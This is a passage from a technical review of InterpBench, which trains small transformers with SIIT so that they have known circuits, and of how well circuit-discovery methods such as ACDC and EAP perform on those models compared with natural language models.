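Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training or SIIT, adds a second loss for the components that the program does not use. If U is such a component and y_b is the correct output for the base input, the strictness loss is

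Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, U) ).

The output should stay correct no matter which source U's activation comes from. In the example above, swapping the first unmapped node's activation gives an output of 11 instead of 8, so the strictness loss is 9 with squared error. Training can reduce this loss by making the node depend less on x.

A third loss, the behaviour loss, compares the network's normal output with the correct one. For each batch of base and source inputs, the original training loop does the following:

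1. It swaps a randomly chosen mapped component in both models, computes the IIT loss and updates the weights.
2. It swaps a randomly chosen unmapped component in the new network, computes the strictness loss and updates the weights again.
3. It runs the new network without any swap, computes the behaviour loss and updates the weights a third time.

The team gave the IIT and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the program. In a trial on four programs, a strictness weight of 0.5 worked best on average. Lower weights let components outside the mapping affect the output more often, while higher weights made the mapped components match the compiled model less well. Results also varied with the random start. For seven programs, the team trained from ten random starts each, and interchange intervention accuracy after 20 passes through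 the data had an average standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Gupta recalls that the team also tried freezing the weights outside the circuit and blocking gradients there, but neither worked as well as the strictness loss. He suspects that the unused components, which started with random weights, kept adding noise to the small residual stream. The strictness loss drastically reduced the activations of some of these components.

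The training still lets an unmapped node contribute to the output, as long as its contribution is constant. Suppose the mapped node computes 3x and an unmapped node always writes 2. For x = 2, the output is 6 + 2 = 8. Swapping in the unmapped node's value from another input replaces 2 with 2, so the loss is zero. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a component may be constant on inputs like those in training but vary on others.

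For the models they added later, they switched to summing the three losses and updating the weights once per batch, which they found more stable. They also reduced the weight the optimiser gives to earlier gradients, and lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0002 during training.

The more important change is that the new version includes each outside component in the swap with a probability of 50 per cent, to prevent backup behaviour. If training swaps only one outside component at a time, the others still carry information about the base input, and the network can learn to use them to repair the damage. In a network with eight outside components, the new version swaps four at a time on average, and all eight about once in 256 draws. Larger swaps alone would not be enough, because they can hide faults. In the 3x + 2 example, swapping both unmapped nodes together gives 8 + 5 − 5 = 8,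 which is still the correct output. Random subsets swap exactly one of the two nodes in half of the draws, which exposes the fault.

### The 86 models

The first version of InterpBench, from July 2024, had 17 models, and the current one has 86. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs: 26 that the team generated with GPT-4 and 59 from TracrBench, Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. The last follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name. (The program that removes consecutive duplicate tokens appears among both the original and the added models, so there may be only 84 different programs.)

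The new networks are larger than the compiled ones in some respects. Tracr models usually have one or two attention heads per layer, and Gupta and colleagues raised this to as many as four so that some heads could lie outside the circuit. They halved the size of each head, made the residual stream as wide as a layer's heads combined, and gave each MLP four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The model for completing names has six layers of four heads and a stream of 64 dimensions. Its circuit has three steps, each mapped to an entire layer. The first finds a repeated name, the second passes this on, and the third raises the scores of all names except the repeated one.

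The circuits are tiny. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* adds a description of each component's role, based on the source programs, to 84 InterpBench models. This took only 163 descriptions, or fewer than two per model on average.

The ground-truth circuit is also less detailed than the circuits some search methods can find. SIIT treats an attention head as one unit, so training may place a computation in the part that determines where the head attends, the part that carries the information, or both. Methods such as ACDC can examine these parts separately. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a whole head as found if a method selects any part of it.

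The team trained each of the original models until it scored 100 per cent on interchange intervention accuracy, which Geiger and colleagues use, and on strict interchange intervention accuracy. The strict measure is the share of cases in which the output stays the same when a component outside the circuit receives a source activation. The team calculated both on random validation inputs, a fifth as many as the 20,000 to 120,000 training inputs, so a perfect score does not rule out errors on other inputs.

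Many of the later models fall slightly short of the target. The model that reverses its input scored 99.978 per cent on the first measure and 99.996 on the second, and the model that counts how often each token occurs scored 99.919 and 99.623. The compiled circuit therefore describes these models only approximately, even by the standard used to train them.

Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used SIIT to train the same compiled program into networks with two to six layers, two to eight heads and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Interpretations of many different networks can therefore be checked against the same known program.

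Others have found the method harder to use. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) needed more labelled circuits to train a network that predicts circuits in unseen models. They applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench and kept only the eight whose trained models passed their check. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, includes a model for completing names that is the same size as InterpBench's and closely follows its recipe. Training it took 70 hours on a powerful H100 graphics card, after a search for good loss weights.

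Gupta now doubts that the approach can scale. He writes that the team took a long time to make it work even on Tracr programs, and that the number of possible interventions increases exponentially with the number of components. He calls the work elegant but "completely useless". That verdict is too harsh, since *MIB* still uses the method, and so do Tan and colleagues, who know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers.

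### Testing one component at a time

To check the finished circuits, Gupta and colleagues ablated each component of the 16 original Tracr-based models and measured its effect as the share of outputs that changed. For the two programs that output numbers, they counted an output as changed if it differed by 0.05 or more.

The results with interchange interventions are close to ideal. The median effect outside the circuit is zero in every model. The largest effect outside it is 0.09, in frac_prevs, followed by 0.04 in a program that extracts the unique tokens from its input. In most models, swapping a component inside the circuit changes the output every time.

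This test resembles the training, so a good result is unsurprising. Mean ablation is a more independent test because training never included average activations. With mean ablation, also, no component outside the circuit has an effect above 0.09.

Zero ablation gives a different picture. The table compares the ranges of effects for four programs.

| Program | Inside, interchange | Outside, interchange | Inside, zero | Outside, zero |
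|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (case 3) | 1.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.72–0.97 | 0.00–0.43 |
| Fraction of open minus close tokens (case 4) | 0.71–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Spam detection (case 20) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Sentiment of emojis (case 36) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

In case 4, the median effect outside the circuit is 0.75, and at least one outside component changes the output every time it is ablated. In case 20, zeroing the circuit doesn't change the output, but zeroing an outside component sometimes does. In eight of the 16 models, zeroing at least one outside component changes the output.

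Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The constant contributions that the strictness loss permits could explain much of the pattern. If an outside component in case 4 always adds 0.1 to the answer, zeroing it shifts every output by more than the tolerance of 0.05, even though the component carries no information about the input. The team's follow-up partly supports this explanation, since most of the outside components with large effects had small activations that varied little. The team could not explain one exception, the last MLP in case 11, which counts words by length.

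For single components, the answer key is reliable if "outside the circuit" means "carries no information that affects the answer", but unreliable if it means "can be deleted". Miller and colleagues also found that results depended on the kind of ablation in a compiled model. A benchmark that used zero ablation on case 4 would penalise a search method for including components whose removal changes the output.

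The key could also be wrong by listing parts that the network doesn't need. In case 8, whose program returns its input unchanged, the effects inside the circuit range from 0 to 1, so at least one listed component has no measurable effect. The network matches the compiled model on these swaps, so presumably the compiled component has no effect either and the error is in the label rather than the training. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that missed listed connections account for 72 to 81 per cent of the errors that three search methods make on InterpBench. The methods may be too cautious, but the trained networks could also hardly use some of those connections.

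### Removing everything outside the circuit

To test whether the circuits are sufficient, Gupta and colleagues also mean-ablated all components outside the circuit at once in each of the same 16 models. The next table compares the results with those from mean-ablating one component at a time.

| Program | Largest effect of one outside component | Accuracy with all outside components ablated |
|---|---|---|
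| Fraction of "x" (case 3) | 0.09 | 0.0 |
| Fraction of open minus close tokens (case 4) | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| Identity (case 8) | 0.01 | 0.632 |
| Repeating each token (case 26) | 0.00 | 0.641 |
| Unique tokens (case 21) | 0.04 | 0.889 |
| Spam detection (case 20) | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Sentiment of emojis (case 36) | 0.00 | 1.0 |

Cases 20 and 36 pass perfectly, and case 3 fails completely. Of the 14 models that output categories, seven keep an accuracy of at least 0.9.

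The team offers two explanations. The first is the error tolerance. Cases 3 and 4 output numbers, which count as wrong if they are off by 0.05, while a model that chooses between categories is still right after small shifts as long as the correct category keeps the highest score. Loosening the tolerance raises accuracy in case 3 to 28.9 per cent at 0.1, 84.1 per cent at 0.25 and 98.9 per cent at 0.5.

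For this program, however, the looser tolerances are weak tests. The output is a fraction between 0 and 1, so a tolerance of 0.25 accepts 1/3 when the right answer is 1/2, and a model that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. The figures show that the ablated network's answers are usually roughly right, but not that it still computes the fraction. The tolerance also can't explain case 8, where the model only has to repeat its input and still makes mistakes more than a third of the time.

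The second explanation is that ablating many components together pushes the activations off distribution, into combinations that the network never produces on real inputs. Gupta and colleagues note that natural models have the same problem. The explanation is plausible, particularly because these 16 models learned to handle only one swap at a time. It is also consistent with an odd result. The model that creates abbreviations does better when the outside components output zeros (0.891) than when they output their averages (0.741), so the averages are evidently not neutral.

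Even if this explanation is right, the worry is partly justified. If the strictness loss had made the components outside the circuit constant, as intended, replacing them all with their averages would change nothing. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that some of them vary with the input and that the rest of the network is sensitive to this variation.

The single tests may also have missed small effects that added up. In case 3, eight outside components that each shifted the answer by 0.04 would all count as having no effect. Together they could shift it by 0.32, which is within the range of most of the errors Gupta and colleagues observed. The answer key would then be missing many weak contributions, like the faint effects outside the accepted circuit in GPT-2. The published results cannot distinguish this possibility from a network that malfunctions in an unfamiliar state.

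Two further tests could help explain the failures. One would give all the outside components their activations from the same source input, so that their values are at least consistent with each other. The other would repeat the joint ablation on the newer models, whose training already included swaps of many outside components. If those models kept their accuracy, that would suggest the original training procedure caused the failures. Gupta and colleagues report the joint ablation only for the 16 older models.

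## How closely semi-synthetic models resemble natural ones

Gupta and colleagues claim that InterpBench's models are more realistic than compiled ones, and they support this with two comparisons, one of weights and one of behaviour during a circuit search. For these comparisons they trained new models with the same architecture as the corresponding Tracr models, instead of using the models in the collection, so that extra connections could not distort the results. This gave them up to four networks for each task: the compiled model, a natural model that learned only from correct answers, an SIIT model, and an IIT model trained without the strictness loss.

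### Comparing the weights

Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of one matrix in one program, frac_prevs. The first MLP uses this matrix to write to the residual stream. In histograms of the matrix's entries, the compiled model's weights cluster at zero, while the three trained models' weights are more spread out, with distributions almost identical to one another.

They then shifted each set of weights to have a mean of zero and calculated the KL divergence between the histograms. This measure is 0 for identical histograms and grows when one model has many weights where the other has few. For example, if half of a natural model's weights lie close to zero, the KL divergence is 0.02 when it is compared with a model that has 40 per cent of its weights there, and 1.61 when the other model has 99 per cent there. For frac_prevs, the published values are 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for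 the compiled one.

A histogram shows how often each value occurs but not where it occurs. Shuffling the entries of the natural model's matrix would give a histogram with a KL divergence of exactly 0 from the original, but the network would no longer work. Rotating the compiled model's residual stream would also make its histogram look more natural, but the circuit would stay just as simple. The histogram is therefore not evidence of superposition or backup components. Some of the resemblance may also come from the random initial weights, if training leaves many of them almost unchanged.

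### Comparing behaviour under ACDC

The other comparison uses ACDC, which deletes connections that have little effect on the output. Gupta and colleagues ran it at a series of thresholds, and at each one they replaced the rejected components' outputs with their average outputs and measured the model's accuracy. ACDC rejects more components at higher thresholds, so accuracy tends to fall, but at different points in different models. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two series of accuracies.

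| Pair of models | KL divergence of weights (one task) | Correlation under ACDC (mean of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Natural and SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Natural and IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Compiled and SIIT | 9.83 | 0.64 |
| Compiled and IIT | 9.89 | 0.56 |
| SIIT and IIT | 0.04 | 0.79 |

This is better evidence than the histogram because it depends on how the network works, not just on the size of its weights. In a larger sample of 11 randomly chosen tasks, SIIT models also correlated more strongly with natural models than compiled ones did.

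However, correlation ignores the level of accuracy. A model that scores 100, 80 and 40 per cent at three thresholds correlates perfectly with one that scores 60, 40 and 0. A separate plot partly addresses this by showing the average accuracy across thresholds for all 16 original tasks. The SIIT models are closest to the natural ones on this measure too.

The comparison lacks a baseline. Two natural models trained from different random starts would not correlate perfectly either. If their correlation were about 0.8, this test could not distinguish the SIIT models from natural ones, but if it were 0.98, the SIIT models would be clearly different.

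### Does a reliable answer key cost realism?

IIT models look at least as natural as SIIT models on both measures, although IIT does not ensure that the network follows the circuit. The SIIT models correlate slightly more with the compiled models than the IIT models do. The strictness loss may therefore make a network more reliable as a test case but less natural.

Gupta and colleagues think the higher correlation for IIT probably comes from the components that IIT leaves unrestricted, but they consider the differences between the two methods too small to support a substantial claim. Their caution is justified, because the weights come from a single task and the correlations from only five. Using Tracr's own architecture also leaves few components outside the circuit (only two in frac_prevs), which limits the effect of the strictness loss. The released models have more attention heads, so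 the strictness loss could reduce their realism more.

The newer version of SIIT gives a better reason than these numbers to expect a conflict. To keep the answer key short, its training prevents backup components, which natural networks can contain. This conflict is not inevitable, since a key could in principle list the backups too. It also doesn't extend to every kind of realism. For example, a network can spread its variables over many dimensions without any component outside the circuit affecting the answer.

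Its effect is visible in the models that complete sentences with the right name. Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activation with its activation from another input. For the median component in the circuit, this changed 99 per cent of the answers in the InterpBench model and 1.4 per cent in GPT-2 small. Part of the gap may come from size, because the InterpBench model assigns each step of the circuit to an entire layer, while GPT-2 has far more heads to share the work. Even so, the semi-synthetic model is much closer to a compiled model in this respect than to GPT-2, and neither the histogram nor the correlation shows the difference.

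### Three more ways to search for a circuit

Realism matters to a benchmark if it changes how well a method appears to perform. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on both compiled and SIIT models and scored the circuits by AUROC. ACDC did at least as well on the compiled model as on the SIIT model in all but five tasks when they scored connections, and in almost every task when they scored components. The compiled models therefore made ACDC look somewhat better than the SIIT models did.

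They also compared ACDC with other methods on the 16 original SIIT models. Subnetwork probing learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1, for every component, as Edge Pruning does for connections. An edge-level version of subnetwork probing learns a mask for every connection instead.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of each ablation without carrying it out. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, *MIB* gives the estimate as

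(*a*ᵤ − *a*ᵤ′) · ∂*m*/∂*a*ᵥ,

where *a*ᵤ and *a*ᵤ′ are the outputs of *u* on the normal and the source input, *a*ᵥ is the input of *v*, and *m* is the chosen measure of performance. In words, EAP multiplies the change in the signal by the slope of the measure. A few runs of the model give estimates for all connections together, whereas ACDC has to test each one. The price is that EAP treats a curve as a straight line.

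EAP with integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between the source input and the normal input. Gupta and colleagues used ten points.

### The ranking on 16 models

The next table compares ACDC's AUROCs with those of the other methods. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC AUROC is higher than one from the other method, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

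| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The clearest new result is that ACDC beat node-level subnetwork probing. The two methods had scored about the same in earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues, which used two compiled models and a few circuits found by hand. Gupta and colleagues found no clear difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients, while plain EAP did badly. There were exceptions. For example, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters.

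It is unclear whether the models' realism produced the new verdict on subnetwork probing. Sixteen models give a test more statistical power than a handful, however realistic they are, and the comparison between compiled and SIIT models covers only ACDC. The scoring also puts the node-level method at a disadvantage. Because the method selects components, Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as found whenever the method kept both components it joins. Suppose A feeds B and B feeds C, but A does not feed C directly. A search that correctly finds all three components is still counted as finding a false connection from A to C.

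Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both versions of subnetwork probing. This is too strong for the edge-level version, because the effect size of 0.541 is below their own threshold of 0.56 for a small effect. The p-values also do not fit the test the paper names, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which treats two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 scores in each set, that test would give a p-value of about 0.02 for an effect size of 0.742 and about 0.7 for 0.541. Several of the published p-values are exact multiples of 1/32,768, as expected from a test that compares two methods model by model. Such a test suits the data, since every method ran on the same 16 models. ACDC probably beats the edge-level version fairly often, but by a small margin.

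### Very small gradients

Plain EAP and subnetwork probing both depend on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Gupta and colleagues found that the SIIT models had very small gradients. They suggest that training the models to 100 per cent on both intervention measures may have caused this, and that the small gradients could explain why these two methods did worse than ACDC, which performs real ablations.

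This can happen, for example, in a model that chooses between two answers. Its margin is the raw score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss, which Gupta and colleagues used for EAP on models that output categories, is then ln(1 + *e*^(−margin)). Suppose an ablation reverses the margin.

| | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before and after ablation | 1 and −1 | 10 and −10 |
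| True rise in loss | 1 | 10 |
| Rise estimated by EAP | 0.54 | 0.0009 |

The loss of the confident model is nearly flat around its normal output, so EAP predicts almost no effect from an ablation that makes the answer wrong. Integrated gradients average the slope between margins of 10 and −10, which includes the steep part of the curve. This average is −1/2, and multiplying it by the change of −20 gives the correct increase in loss, 10. This fits the finding that the small gradients did not seem to harm EAP with integrated gradients.

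However, small gradients can lower an AUROC only if they shrink some estimates by a larger factor than others, because AUROC depends only on the order of the connections. This could happen inside an attention head that gives one position nearly all its attention. A small change to the match scores then has almost no effect, so EAP underrates the connections that supply those scores, even if a full ablation would redirect the head.

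If this explanation is right, some methods score lower on the benchmark because of a by-product of its training. A different performance measure could reduce the problem. *MIB* uses the difference between the raw scores of two answers, which is the margin itself in the example above, so the slope is always 1 however confident the model is. On a semi-synthetic model built with InterpBench's method, plain EAP with interchange interventions scored 0.73 in *MIB*, slightly above one version of EAP with integrated gradients at 0.71. The different measure may explain this result, but the two studies also differ in their models and tasks.

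### How little a tiny circuit can distinguish

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* repeats the comparison of the two EAP methods on the same 16 models, but uses one circuit per method instead of a ranking. It counts as errors the connections that a method wrongly adds or misses. Plain EAP averages 3.08 errors per model and EAP with integrated gradients averages 2.19, the same order that Gupta and colleagues found.

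The circuits behind these numbers are small. The answer keys list 53 connections in total, or 3.31 per model, so a method that always returned an empty circuit would make an average of 3.31 errors per model, hardly more than plain EAP. Nine of the 16 keys contain only two connections, and on all nine, EAP with integrated gradients finds one of the two and adds no false ones. Circuits this small can show that a method is poor, but they make it hard to tell a good method from a very good one.

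The paper also introduces CircuitLasso, a method that uses no ablations. It records activations and fits a sparse linear regression that predicts later components from earlier ones. It makes 2.34 errors per model, almost as few as EAP with integrated gradients. In a network that performs a single task, correlation between two components is apparently a good guide to whether they are connected. There is less reason to trust correlation in language models. When the researchers applied CircuitLasso to features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, which they call a spurious correlation.

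The answer keys complicate any score based on connections, because SIIT controls which components matter but not which routes information takes between them. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the connections in InterpBench's lists can leave out contributions that its component-based evaluation retains. A method that reports an unlisted connection may therefore lose points even when it describes the network correctly. To avoid leaving out these contributions, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which produced reference circuits of 72 to 587 connections for the ten models they studied.

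### The same task in three models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, allows a more direct comparison with natural models because it tests circuit-finding methods on both its own semi-synthetic model and natural language models that perform the same name-completion task. For the semi-synthetic model, it reports an AUROC. The natural models have no known correct circuit, so *MIB* scores their circuits by faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that a circuit recovers. It measures faithfulness for circuits containing from 0.1 per cent to all of the model's connections and averages the distance from 1, so lower scores are better.

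| Method | Semi-synthetic model (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learns masks) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP with interchange interventions | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
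| EAP with integrated gradients, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (compares signals, no ablation) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact ablation of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Several methods rank differently on the semi-synthetic model than on natural ones. Exact ablation does worse than random scores on the semi-synthetic model but is the best method on GPT-2. Mean ablation ranks second on the semi-synthetic model but falls far behind interchange interventions on GPT-2. Information flow routes match one version of EAP with integrated gradients on the semi-synthetic model but do much worse than it on both natural models.

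The natural models rank the methods differently from each other too. A rank correlation is 1 if two models put the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation calculated from the published scores of all ten methods is about 0.65 between the semi-synthetic model and Qwen, about 0 between the semi-synthetic model and GPT-2, and 0.47 between GPT-2 and Qwen. These figures are rough because there are so few methods, and exact ablation alone strongly affects them. They give no sign that the semi-synthetic model is a worse guide to Qwen than GPT-2 is.

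The scores also measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's output without containing the right connections, and *MIB* evaluates faithfulness with interchange interventions, which favours circuits found using those interventions. Relying on a single semi-synthetic model also adds noise. Random scores should average an AUROC of 0.5, but three random runs averaged 0.44, so a lead of 0.03 is weak evidence of a real difference.

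*MIB* includes a semi-synthetic model because it permits exact scoring, but describes InterpBench's tasks as relatively simple. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a competition based on *MIB* scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, and that entries combining several methods did particularly well. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes InterpBench's models as more realistic, but criticises benchmarks of this kind for testing only whether a method locates a circuit, and not whether it can explain what the parts do.

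### Is InterpBench a "worst-case analysis"?

Gupta and colleagues argue that, even with such small models, InterpBench serves as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that methods that cannot find accurate circuits in it will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. The phrase is confusing because a worst case is normally the hardest one, and these models are meant to be easy. Lindner and colleagues made the same argument when they called compiled models a minimum bar.

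The published scores do not support a general rule that methods that fail on semi-synthetic models also fail to find faithful circuits in natural ones. Plain EAP did little better than an empty circuit on the 16 semi-synthetic models. On Llama-3.1 8B, however, *MIB* reports a distance of 0.01 for EAP on completing names, compared with 0.74 for random scores. Exact ablation failed on *MIB*'s semi-synthetic model but came first on GPT-2. Neither language model is state of the art, and a faithful circuit may still be the wrong one, but the rule is about faithfulness. *MIB* suggests that exact ablation did poorly because its long running time meant using fewer examples. Exact ablation also tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many. A poor score on a semi-synthetic model is therefore a reason to look for the cause, such as flat gradients or too few examples,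 before rejecting the method.

### Zero ablation fails in both kinds of model

Semi-synthetic models share one important difficulty with natural ones. Geng and colleagues took known circuits from ten of the newer InterpBench models and for four tasks in pretrained language models. They made altered versions of each circuit by swapping some of its parts for the same number from outside it. They counted how often a standard faithfulness score was better for the version that reproduced the model's answers less well on new inputs.

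| Replacement used for scoring | Wrong preferences, pretrained models | Wrong preferences, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another input | 4.4–7.8% | 0.7–16.3% |
| Zeros | 18.6–53.4% | 8.4–70.2% |

Zero ablation was far less reliable in all 14 tasks. Geng and colleagues also compared the known circuit with altered ones for an InterpBench model that swaps neighbouring elements of a list. Zero ablation gave the worse circuit the better score in 71.7 per cent of these pairs, and the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. ACDC did better with zero ablation on both compiled circuits, so a researcher who had only compiled models would have reached the opposite conclusion. At least on the choice of ablation, the results from semi-synthetic models are consistent with those from pretrained ones.

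When the replacement values came from another input, nine of the ten InterpBench models had error rates of 4.5 per cent or less, while three of the four pretrained tasks had higher rates. That fits SIIT's training, which uses this kind of replacement. The newer circuits also seem more robust. When Geng and colleagues replaced all the signals outside the known circuits with values from another input, the circuits still gave the full model's answer in 97.33 to 100 per cent of cases. Several of the 16 older models had done much worse in a similar test that used averages as the replacement values. The two tests also differ in the connections they keep, but the result fits the explanation that the older models failed because their training had swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time.

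## Several known circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model performs a single task, but a language model uses the same parameters for many. To test whether an interpretability method can distinguish between tasks, researchers need models with several circuits, at least some of them known.

### Circuits that share an MLP

In 2024, two researchers building on InterpBench trained transformers in which several known circuits run through the same MLPs. They used SIIT, the training method behind InterpBench, and kept the circuits in separate attention heads. They designed four tasks:

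- deciding at every position whether the brackets so far are balanced
- deciding whether a string has more opening than closing brackets
- blanking out each letter that repeats the one before it, so that "a a b c c a" becomes "a _ b c _ a"
- blanking out each letter that has appeared anywhere before, so that "a a b c c a b c" becomes "a _ b c _ _ _ _"

The letter tasks come from InterpBench, but the researchers designed new circuits for them. Each step of a circuit is simple enough for one attention head or one MLP. The circuit for balanced brackets adds 1 for every opening bracket and subtracts 1 for every closing one. A string is balanced if the running total ends at zero and never falls below it. The string "())(" ends at zero but fails because its total is −1 after the third bracket. Random strings are almost never balanced, so a network that always answered "no" could be right about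 99 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore trained on many strings that fail only one of the two conditions, which also made it more likely that an interchange intervention would change the answer.

Each circuit was first trained alone to check that a transformer could learn it, and then the tasks were combined. Every input to a combined model starts with a token that identifies the task, and a spare attention head is assigned to read it. The known program runs all the tasks side by side and returns the answer to the selected task. If several circuits use the same MLP, an intervention on that MLP swaps all their variables together.

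Swapping the task token can create inputs that make no sense. In the researchers' example, the tasks reuse the same symbol numbers, so a bracket program can read "a" and "b" as brackets, but "c" has no counterpart. The researchers replaced such symbols with random brackets, but they seem to have done this only in the known program. If so, the network has to match an answer that depends on a random choice it has no access to, which no network could do perfectly.

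The training already included the changes that the newer InterpBench models use. The researchers also reduced the weight of the behaviour loss from 1 to 0.4, the same as the strictness loss. Both losses reward correct answers, but the behaviour loss encourages the network to use all its components, while the strictness loss discourages it from using those outside the circuit. The researchers kept the weight of the IIT loss at 1 because they considered matching the known program the hardest part. They aimed for 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary inputs and on both intervention measures, using 2,000 validation inputs per task. Their check tested every mapped component, whereas the earlier procedure had tested only one per batch.

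The researchers hoped that the shared MLPs would contain polysemantic neurons, but they ran out of time before looking for any. They had also planned to train sparse autoencoders on the models. No one appears to have published either test since.

Sharing an MLP does not guarantee polysemantic neurons. SIIT treats the MLP as one unit, so each task can use separate neurons within it. A neuron active in two tasks may still have a single meaning. For example, both bracket tasks depend on the difference between opening and closing brackets, which a network could compute just once.

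Superposition is even less certain. The researchers note that it would require many more tasks or a much narrower residual stream. Each input also belongs to only one task, so the features of different tasks are never needed together. A neuron could detect repeated letters in one task and count brackets in another without interference, if later components take the task token into account. In a language model, by contrast, many features can be active at once.

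Even a test with sparse autoencoders might not settle the matter. The researchers point out that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, they would not know whether the autoencoder or SIIT was at fault.

### A known program among GPT-2's own circuits

*Tracr-Injection* fits a compiled model's residual stream into that of GPT-2-large. The resulting test model is far more crowded, because the injected program shares its layers with everything GPT-2 learned from ordinary text. Vergara-Browne and Soto present the method as a way to benchmark circuit discovery on language models.

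They measured the loss in the model's performance by perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Before any change, GPT-2's perplexity was 569.7 on a collection of Shakespeare's writing that was not in the training data.

| Program | Perplexity after injection | Perplexity after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after injection | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning |
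|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 569.9 | 569.3 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Counting "x" | 571.4 | 571.2 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Addition | 572.4 | 570.1 | 95.0% | 99.7% |

Perplexity rises by at most about half a per cent. However, a perplexity near 570 means the model already predicted this text poorly, so the test might miss some damage. The model also keeps its performance on two classification tasks and on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The clearest loss is in addition, where the injected model gets 5 per cent of sums wrong and the fine-tuned one gets 0.3 per cent wrong.

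To locate the program, Vergara-Browne and Soto used the linear map from training. Each of its outputs corresponds to a labelled variable in the compiled model, so they could decode GPT-2's residual stream into the program's variables. Their noise test confirms that GPT-2 uses the mapped subspace, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-2 also uses something else, such as a learned shortcut that works alongside the program.

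Tests on unfamiliar inputs suggest that whether injection helps depends on the program. It helped with bracket strings that are almost balanced (96.6 per cent correct, against 75.3 after fine-tuning) and with an extra type of bracket (99.1 against 84.3). But in counting, replacing the filler letter "y" with "z" reduced accuracy to 4.6 per cent. A general procedure for counting "x" would not depend on the filler, although the compiled program may not have had "z" in its vocabulary. Vergara-Browne and Soto ran each experiment with a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

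The training loss specifies which variables the residual stream should contain after each layer, but not which attention heads or MLP neurons should compute them. Circuit discovery methods such as ACDC search for those components. A researcher could use an injected model to check whether a method finds the right directions in the stream, but would need further experiments to learn which heads belong to the circuit.

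### Computing many functions with shared neurons

Researchers who set the weights by hand can decide exactly how circuits overlap. For example, suppose a network receives 1,000 inputs that are each 0 or 1, and has to compute for every pair whether both are 1. Using a separate neuron for each pair would require 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed a single layer that needs far fewer neurons. In a simple version of this design, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and computes

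ReLU(sum of its inputs − 1).

The neuron is therefore active only if at least two of its inputs are 1. A later layer computes whether A and B are both 1 by averaging all the neurons that take both as inputs.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reading any given input. About 25 neurons then read both A and B. If A and B are 1 and everything else is 0, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. If A and C are 1 but B is 0, only the neurons among the 25 that also read C are active. That is 5 per cent of them on average, so the average output is about 0.05 when it should be 0. These errors add up when many inputs are 1 at once, so the design needs sparse inputs, as ordinary superposition does. Some pairs will also have larger errors by chance.

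This is computation in superposition, meaning that the network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Hänni and colleagues also designed layers that correct errors between steps. These layers let a deep network of width *d* imitate a logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5.

### From logic gates to small networks

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to complete small networks. They write many of them into one large network as follows:

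1. Each small network gets a random subspace of the large residual stream in place of its own stream. In a wide stream, random subspaces are almost perpendicular.
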